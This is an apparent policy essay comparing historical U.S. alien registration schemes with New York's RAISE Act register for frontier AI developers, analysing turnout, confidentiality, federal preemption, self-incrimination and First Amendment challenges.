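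President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security on 20 January 2025 to make sure that everyone still unregistered complied, and to treat failure to register as an enforcement priority. Before a new online form became the official way to register on 11 April, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said she would use every available tool, including penalties for not registering, to make people in the country illegally "self-deport". Harvard Law Review's *The Immigrant Registration Requirement’s Self-Incrimination Problem* describes the choice these people faced as lose-lose, because they could either give the government what it needed to find, prosecute and deport them, or refuse and risk a fine or prison.

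Few of the people required to register did so. The count in Nepyork's *USCIS Receives Nearly 47,000 Alien Registration Submissions* (29 April 2025) was about 1.5 per cent of the 3.2 million people who, on the highest estimate, had to register. USCIS's final rule, *Alien Registration Form and Evidence of Registration*, published on 29 June 2026, reported 142,982 forms by 7 May, about three times the earlier count and 4.5 per cent of 3.2 million. The agency had planned for 1.4 million a year in its *Supporting Statement for Biographic Information (Registration)*.

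The final rule also raised the estimate of people affected to between 2.9 and 3.5 million, because the earlier estimate had left out about 500,000 Canadians who drive across the border each year and stay for a month or more.

| | Canadians | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms accepted by 7 May 2026 | 78,944 | 64,038 | 142,982 |
| People thought to be affected | About 500,000 | 2.4 to 3.0 million | 2.9 to 3.5 million |
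| Forms as a share of people affected | 16% | 2.1% to 2.7% | 4.1% to 4.9% |

These shares are probably too low. USCIS calls its estimate a maximum, and some of the people in it have since left or registered in another way, for instance when they were placed in removal proceedings. Canadians can also ask for an arrival record at the border instead of using the form. But even if half of the non-Canadians had left or registered by other means, the form would have reached only 4 or 5 per cent of those remaining.

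The final rule did nothing to reassure them. One commenter contrasted the 2025 version with 1940, citing the Attorney General's successful efforts to encourage registration. Another asked the department not to pass the information to immigration officers except in cases such as fraud, crime or danger to the public. The department refused, noting that immigration officers had long been able to read the agency's files and that the law lets the Secretary decide who sees registration records.

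The new rule also quoted Robert Jackson, the Attorney General in 1940, who had said that individual records removed any excuse for "indiscriminating dragnet procedures". Jackson had meant this as a reassurance, but the rule used it to support a register whose stated benefits include letting officers know where people are.

The current law says that registration records "shall be confidential", much as the 1940 Act did, and both let the official in charge make exceptions. Registrants in 1940 and 2025 therefore had nearly the same legal protection. But officials in 2025 said they would use the records differently, and people with no legal status had good reason to believe them.

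### How much of the difference was fear

Fear of deportation was only one of several differences between 1940, 2002 and 2025.

| | 1940 | 2002–03, men called in | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to register | Nearly all non-citizens | Male temporary visitors from 25 countries | Mostly people who had entered without inspection, plus some Canadian visitors |
| Typical legal position | Settled for many years | Admitted legally, though some had overstayed | No legal status, except the Canadians |
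| Official message | No witch hunt | Screening for national security | Register or face penalties; leave if here illegally |
| Procedure | A clerk at one of 7,500 offices, with sample forms in six languages | In person at an immigration office | Online, in English, about two and a half hours, then fingerprints for most |
| Result | 4.9 million; share unknown | 83,519; share unknown | 142,982 forms, under 5 per cent of the estimated total |

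The 1940 turnout is a poor standard for 2025 because it included noncitizens of every legal status. By 2025, visa holders and permanent residents already counted as registered, and the new form was for the remaining noncitizens. A fair comparison would be with people who had entered illegally before 1940, but nobody knows how many of them registered.

The proof of registration differed too. In the early 1940s every registrant received the same receipt card, according to the U.S. Committee for Refugees and Immigrants, so the card showed only that its holder had registered. The 2025 certificate names the new form, which few people need if they have other immigration papers. An officer who sees one can guess that its holder is in the country illegally, unless the holder is Canadian, because Canadians can often visit legally without those papers.

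Canadians filed at six or seven times the rate of everyone else, although both groups had the same form, the same months to file it and the same penalties. This is the best evidence that fear mattered. Some of the gap must come from language, and from Canadians not having to give fingerprints. But a Canadian retiree spending the winter in Florida also had almost nothing to lose by registering.

The penalty for not registering may also have seemed remote. The maximum is now $5,000 and six months in prison, but the Congressional Research Service reports that prosecutions under these laws have been rare. Some began in 2025, according to the Harvard essay. Someone who had lived in the country unregistered for twenty years without trouble could reasonably have expected that to continue.

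The evidence better supports the idea that people weigh the harm from registering against the penalty for not registering than the idea that they learn from earlier registers. In 2025 officials announced their intentions, so people could be wary without remembering 1942 or 2002. Those episodes may still have influenced people through their advisers. The ILRC cites both in its comment and publishes guidance for lawyers on how to discuss registration with their clients.

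### What AI developers have to lose

A government cannot deport an AI company, and most developers want to operate openly because they need customers, investors and chips. New York learns little new when a company files a name, an address and three contacts, so even the modest daily penalty should be enough to make companies file.

Companies worry more about revealing research that rivals could copy and about making admissions that could help someone sue them. These risks grow as the state asks for more information. Suppose New York's office, DIGIT, asked about planned training runs, and a developer thought there was a 1 per cent chance that its answer would reach a competitor and cost it $100 million. The expected cost of answering would be $1 million, compared with $365,000 for a full year of daily penalties.

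The developer in this example would probably register but file a vague answer that was hard to call false. A frightened immigrant who doesn't register leaves a gap in coverage that officials might eventually notice, but a wary company can register on time and disclose almost nothing. DIGIT should therefore judge developers' trust by how specific their filings are, rather than by whether every expected company has registered.

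The worry about liability is harder to answer. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the state's attorney general enforces the Act. The Act punishes a company for concealing an incident, but reporting one could help officials or victims build a case under other laws. The immigrant in an INS office in 2003 had a similar problem, because telling the truth gave evidence to the people who might act against him. The company is in a much better position, since it has lawyers, limited liability and no family at risk, but it has the same reason to admit as little as it can.

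New York could reduce this fear without promising immunity by writing down, before the first reports arrive, which offices may read them and for what purposes. For example, a rule could allow DIGIT to share incident reports with the attorney general only when it suspects concealment or a false statement. Investigators would still be free to find evidence by other means. The drawback is that a company could report a serious failure early in the hope of slowing down an investigation.

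### Who may read the register

The 1940 Act made the whole record secret, including the fact that a particular person had registered. Under the RAISE Act, New York publishes the list of companies that have filed, without their contacts' details, but exempts incident reports and quarterly risk summaries from its public-records law.

New York's exemption from public-records requests suits AI developers better than the 1940 confidentiality rule suited non-citizens. Developers most want to keep their filings from competitors and potential litigants, who are outside the government and would otherwise be able to request them. Non-citizens were mainly in danger from the government itself, and a rule against outsiders couldn't protect them from that. The exemption does less to prevent theft. A state database with details of unreleased models would attract spies and criminals, so DIGIT should collect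 no more technical detail than its staff will use.

The weak point of both laws is that they let officials share the records with other agencies. A developer that trusts DIGIT may not trust an agency in another state, or a federal department that wants its plans for other purposes. Sharing is still useful, because several states will be reading similar reports with few experts. Publishing a list of the agencies that receive the records would take little effort and would tell developers what to expect.

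A serious objection to keeping the reports secret at all is that the public cannot tell whether officials acted on an account of a dangerous failure if only officials can read it. Immigration clerks left unprocessed address notices in a box, and outsiders learned how little the agency did with them only when congressional auditors investigated. A newspaper that wanted to know how New York had handled a loss of control would face the same difficulty.

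Supporters of secrecy can argue that companies would put far less in their reports if rivals and plaintiffs could read them. They can add that large developers must already publish their safety frameworks and a transparency report for each new model. These are good reasons to withhold technical detail, but weak ones for hiding how many incidents the state heard about, how many reports arrived late and how often officials followed them up.

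DIGIT's yearly report could include those numbers. With perhaps a dozen registrants, readers might guess which company was behind a single incident. That risk seems acceptable, and smaller than the risk of an office that nobody can check. New York could also release older reports after a few years, once the models they describe are obsolete, with the technical passages removed.

### Suspecting people and regulating an activity

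The 1940 Act required people to register because they were not citizens, whereas a frontier AI developer would have to register because of the work it does. The bad history of registering non-citizens therefore does not support the argument, which a company might make, that any compulsory register treats the people on it as suspects. In 1940 immigration officials used the registration form to ask about work to advance the politics of a foreign government, but an American citizen who had done the same work did not have to answer. Many registrants could not change their status. American law did not allow immigrants from Japan to naturalise, whatever their conduct.

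New York requires companies to register because of what they do, and training a very large model may endanger other people whoever trains it. Having to register is also not an accusation. Drivers and owners of dangerous machinery have to identify themselves to the state, and hardly anyone thinks worse of them for it.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, American courts similarly tolerate compelled disclosure more readily when the duty is "directed at the public at large", such as filing a tax return, than when it is aimed at a group already suspected of crime. AI developers are a very small group, but New York did not choose them because it suspected them of crime.

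The revenue threshold complicates this defence. A company with $400 million in revenue does not have to register even if it trains the same model, so the duty to register does not depend only on the hazard. Legislators can defend the threshold as a way to spare smaller companies the cost, but a company just above it could fairly ask why its model is more dangerous than the same model from a company just below it.

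The ownership details could also lead officials to suspect people because of their status again. A private developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and some of those owners will be foreign. Collecting their names is reasonable because it shows who controls the company. But if officials began to investigate shareholders, or the engineers listed as contacts, because of where they were born, they would be using the AI register much as the government used the alien register in 1942. DIGIT could rule that out in the regulation that sets the form.

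## Legal challenges to compulsory registration

People who distrust a compulsory register can stay off it and risk the penalty, or ask a court to strike it down. In the twentieth century, non-citizens, Communists and gun owners all challenged such registers in court, and some won. AI companies have started to challenge state disclosure laws, but none appears to have sued over New York's register, which the state cannot enforce before January.

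### State registers and federal law

Pennsylvania lost its register of non-citizens because Congress created a federal one. A three-judge federal court had blocked the state's 1939 law, and Pennsylvania's appeal was pending when Roosevelt signed the 1940 Act. The U.S. Supreme Court heard *Hines v. Davidowitz* in December 1940, two weeks before the federal registration deadline, and ruled against the state on 20 January 1941. The justices applied the law as it stood when they decided the case, so the 1940 Act determined the outcome even though Congress passed it after the suit began.

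Justice Black reasoned that the national government has the stronger claim to regulate foreigners because a country's treatment of them affects its relations with their governments, and disputes about it have sometimes led to war. Congress had used that power to enact what the Court called "a comprehensive and integrated scheme". A state could not add requirements to it, even ones that people could easily obey alongside the federal rules. Congress had chosen a single national registration with no card for the police to inspect, and Pennsylvania's card would have undone that choice.

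Justice Stone, dissenting, saw no conflict between the two laws. He warned judges against taking power from the states by guessing at what Congress had intended. Later courts followed Black's majority opinion. In *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), the Supreme Court held that the sedition title of the 1940 Act, together with later anti-Communist laws, barred Pennsylvania from prosecuting sedition against the United States. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court relied on *Hines* to strike down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to break federal registration rules.

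New York's AI register has no federal counterpart. Congress has never required AI developers to register, the quarterly reports the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 never took effect, and the current federal testing scheme is voluntary. The Court in *Hines* did not decide whether Pennsylvania could have kept its register if Congress had done nothing. But Justice Black's concern about foreign governments applies only weakly to state regulation of companies, and states have long required out-of-state companies to register before doing business locally.

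A developer might argue instead that New York is regulating business in other states, because the duty covers companies that train their models elsewhere and only sell access in New York. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though most of the affected farms were elsewhere. Filing New York's form also costs far less than rebuilding a pig farm to comply with California's law.

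### Federal action against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025. The order does not itself override any state law, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, which counted the RAISE Act among the laws the order might affect. The order told Attorney General Pam Bondi to set up a task force to sue states, and she did so on 9 January 2026. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.

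Such a standard would bring New York closest to Pennsylvania's position in 1941, but an agency can displace state law only within the powers Congress has given it. The commission's powers concern wire and radio communications, and it would have to persuade a court that they extend to a company training a model in its own data centre.

The task force's first prominent case targeted a different kind of law. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 24 April that it had moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues thought the intervention might encourage private challenges to other state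 laws, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado had repealed the law by July, but a new federal proposal still singled it out, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It does not appear to have sued over New York's or California's frontier AI laws. The argument it used against Colorado would not work there, because section 1428 does not regulate what a model produces.

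States have kept legislating regardless, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order. Congress is the more serious threat to their laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its override of state AI laws would last three years, with federal rules replacing the frontier laws of New York, California and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ("Preemption" is the lawyers' word for federal law displacing state law.)

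A three-year suspension would outlast New York's two-year registrations. If the suspension began in mid-2027, every statement filed for the January deadline would have expired before the state could enforce the law again, and DIGIT would have lost the fees that pay its staff.

Obernolte followed the draft in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, but no register. Pennsylvania's register was replaced by a better federal one. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and it displaced section 1428, companies would probably report more about safety than they do now, but the federal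 government, like California's, would have no list of who ought to be reporting.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state laws, but they had not published a text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress had not enacted any of these measures by early December. If it enacts one while a suit over New York's register is pending, the judges will apply the new law, as the justices did in *Hines*.

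### Registers that ask people to confess

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case, and answers on a compulsory form can incriminate someone as effectively as answers in court. An early test came in 1927, when the Supreme Court held that a bootlegger could not refuse to file a tax return, although he might have been entitled to leave particular questions blank. Everyone with enough income had to file, and most of the questions were harmless.

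The Internal Security Act of 1950, which also introduced the January address reports, required Communist organisations to register with the Attorney General. If an organisation failed to do so, its members had to register themselves. The Communist Party refused, and the government ordered two members, William Albertson and Roscoe Proctor, to register. Each day of refusal was a separate offence, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

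In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside orders requiring two Communist Party members to register, because admitting membership could help convict them under the sedition title of the 1940 Act. Justice William Brennan wrote that the form, unlike a tax return, was aimed at "a highly selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities". Congress had barred prosecutors from using the fact of registration as evidence, but the Court found this protection inadequate because investigators could still use the form as a lead.

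In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), Miles Haynes was charged with possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The duty to register fell mainly on people who had obtained such a weapon without following the rules for making or transferring it, so registering came close to admitting a crime. The Court held that properly claiming the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence, but it did not abolish the register. Later that year Congress rewrote the law. It required makers and sellers to register the weapons instead, and barred prosecutors from using the information against a registrant for offences committed before or at the time of registration. The Court upheld the new version in 1971.

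These decisions limit the 2025 alien register more than they would have limited the 1940 one. The 1940 form went to nearly every non-citizen, most of whom had committed no offence by being in the country, though its question about foreign political activity was riskier. The 2025 form is mainly for people who crossed the border without inspection, which is a federal crime. A person charged with not filing it could make an argument much like Haynes's. But the privilege covers only criminal prosecution, so it does not protect against deportation, which courts treat as a civil matter and which most of these people fear more.

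AI companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that only human beings have it. The Court reasoned that a state creates a corporation and grants its powers, and so may inspect its books to check whether it has abused them. Later decisions extended the rule to trade unions and small partnerships. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court ruled five to four that a man who owned all the shares of his company had to hand over its records even if they incriminated him. However, prosecutors could not tell the jury that he personally had produced them.

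Even an individual developer would have a weak self-incrimination claim against section 1428. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is legal, and giving a name and address does not suggest a crime. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Court similarly allowed a state to require drivers involved in accidents to stop and identify themselves.

The people who write a company's filings may still incriminate themselves. The Communist Party used this in its defence in the 1960s. As an organisation it had no privilege against self-incrimination, but any officer who signed its form risked prosecution. In 1963 a federal appeals court reversed the Party's conviction because the government had not shown that anyone was available to sign safely. An AI company could not expect the same result. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court said that a company must appoint someone who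 can answer on its behalf without incriminating himself. If an engineer illegally disabled a safeguard and the model then caused a death, the company would still have to send New York its incident report within seventy-two hours. It could ask a lawyer to write the report from the company's records, and the engineer could refuse to answer questions about his own conduct.

### Factual filings and compelled opinions

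A company's best constitutional argument concerns speech. Requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates its speech, and the result of a challenge may depend on how strictly a court examines the law, as LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, explains. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by narrow means, which it seldom manages. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer whose advertisement did not mention that clients who lost might owe court costs. Under it, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the duty is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

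California has produced most of the recent rulings.

| What the state requires | Who receives it | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Social media companies' policies on hate speech, extremism and disinformation | The attorney general, who publishes it | Probably unconstitutional (Ninth Circuit, 2024) |
| Websites' assessments of the risk that children will see harmful content | The attorney general on request, in confidence | Probably unconstitutional (Ninth Circuit, 2024) |
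| Summaries of the data used to train AI models | The public | Probably constitutional (district court, 2026); appeal pending |
| Greenhouse gas emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy | The public | The state may enforce it (Ninth Circuit, November 2026) |
| Indirect emissions, and financial risks from climate change | The public | Blocked for now (Ninth Circuit, November 2026) |

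The children's case, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), is the hardest to reconcile with the view that confidentiality solves the problem. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, objected that the law made businesses give an opinion about which content might harm children. It objected even though only officials would read the assessments. The social media case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, was decided on a similar point, since a company that defines "extremism" is taking a position in a political argument.

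The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling, reported in Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, roughly fits the same division. A company can read its own fuel and electricity bills, but its indirect emissions depend on estimates about suppliers and customers, and its climate risk is a matter of judgement.

xAI's challenge to the training-data law, AB 2013, is the closest of these cases to frontier AI regulation. The district court refused in March to block the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that reproduced part of the order, the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model. The judge then applied a middle level of scrutiny. xAI also argued that the law took its trade secrets, but it had not identified them precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block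 California AI training data law*. A developer that objected to telling DIGIT about its training runs would probably have to be more specific.

On appeal, xAI wants the courts to limit the *Zauderer* test to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. That would cast doubt on many AI transparency laws, according to LawAI. Lawyers supporting California share the worry, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

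A ruling for xAI would not bind courts in New York, which is in the Second Circuit. That circuit rejected the deception limit in 2001, when it upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for lamps containing mercury. But a ruling for xAI would immediately make California's SB 53 vulnerable to legal challenge, and a disagreement between the circuits would give the Supreme Court a reason to take up the question.

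New York's disclosure statement should survive either way. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to filing information with the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because only the commission would see it. No court seems likely to apply strict scrutiny to every compulsory statement of fact, because that would also put tax returns and company registration in doubt.

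Other duties in the RAISE Act are more vulnerable. A published safety framework is partly opinion, and people disagree publicly about how large the catastrophic risks are, though the state could reply that the company is describing its own practices. The quarterly summaries look more like the children's assessments, but it helps New York that it asks for a summary of any assessment the company has made, while California ordered businesses to form an opinion. If DIGIT wants more information, a request for the date, size and location of a training run would be easier to defend than one for the company's estimate of the chance of disaster.

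The Constitution can also bar the government from demanding facts that reveal private associations. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the forms confidential but accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online, and it had hardly used the names in its investigations. A shareholder would have trouble using the case against section 1428, because owning 5 per cent of an AI developer is an investment rather than a political association. The case still shows that a state is in a weak position in court when it collects names in bulk and hardly uses them.

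### The procedural challenge to the 2025 alien register

The main lawsuit against the revival of alien registration challenged how the government had made the rule. The Department of Homeland Security published it in March 2025 as an interim final rule, which took effect a month later without prior public comment. Federal agencies normally have to invite comments before adopting a rule that changes people's obligations. The department said the rule only set out a procedure, because the duty to register was already in the statute.

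The Coalition for Humane Immigrant Rights and other groups sued in Washington, D.C. They argued that the rule was much more than procedural because it imposed a form, backed by criminal penalties, on millions of people who previously had no way to register. Judge Trevor McFadden refused to block the rule on 10 April, the day before it took effect. He held that the groups had probably not shown the kind of injury that gives an organisation the right to sue, and he did not decide whether the department should have taken comments first. The groups appealed, but registration went ahead and no court is known to have stopped it since.

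The final rule of June 2026 has weakened the complaint, because by then the department had collected and answered comments. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court accepted much the same sequence for another interim rule and declined to consider whether officials had kept an open mind. Criminal defendants have had more success relying on the 1940 act's requirement that a failure to register be wilful. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New Orleans dismissed charges against several men because prosecutors had not shown that they knew they had to register.

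Because the legislature itself enacted section 1428, an AI developer could not bring the same procedural complaint against it, but could bring one against DIGIT. New York agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments before adopting it. If DIGIT added questions about training runs to its online form, a developer could argue that the questions were a rule adopted without that step. Unlike the immigrant groups, a company facing a penalty of $1,000 a day for an incomplete statement could easily show that the dispute affected it. DIGIT can avoid this argument by proposing new questions as a regulation and waiting a few months for comments.
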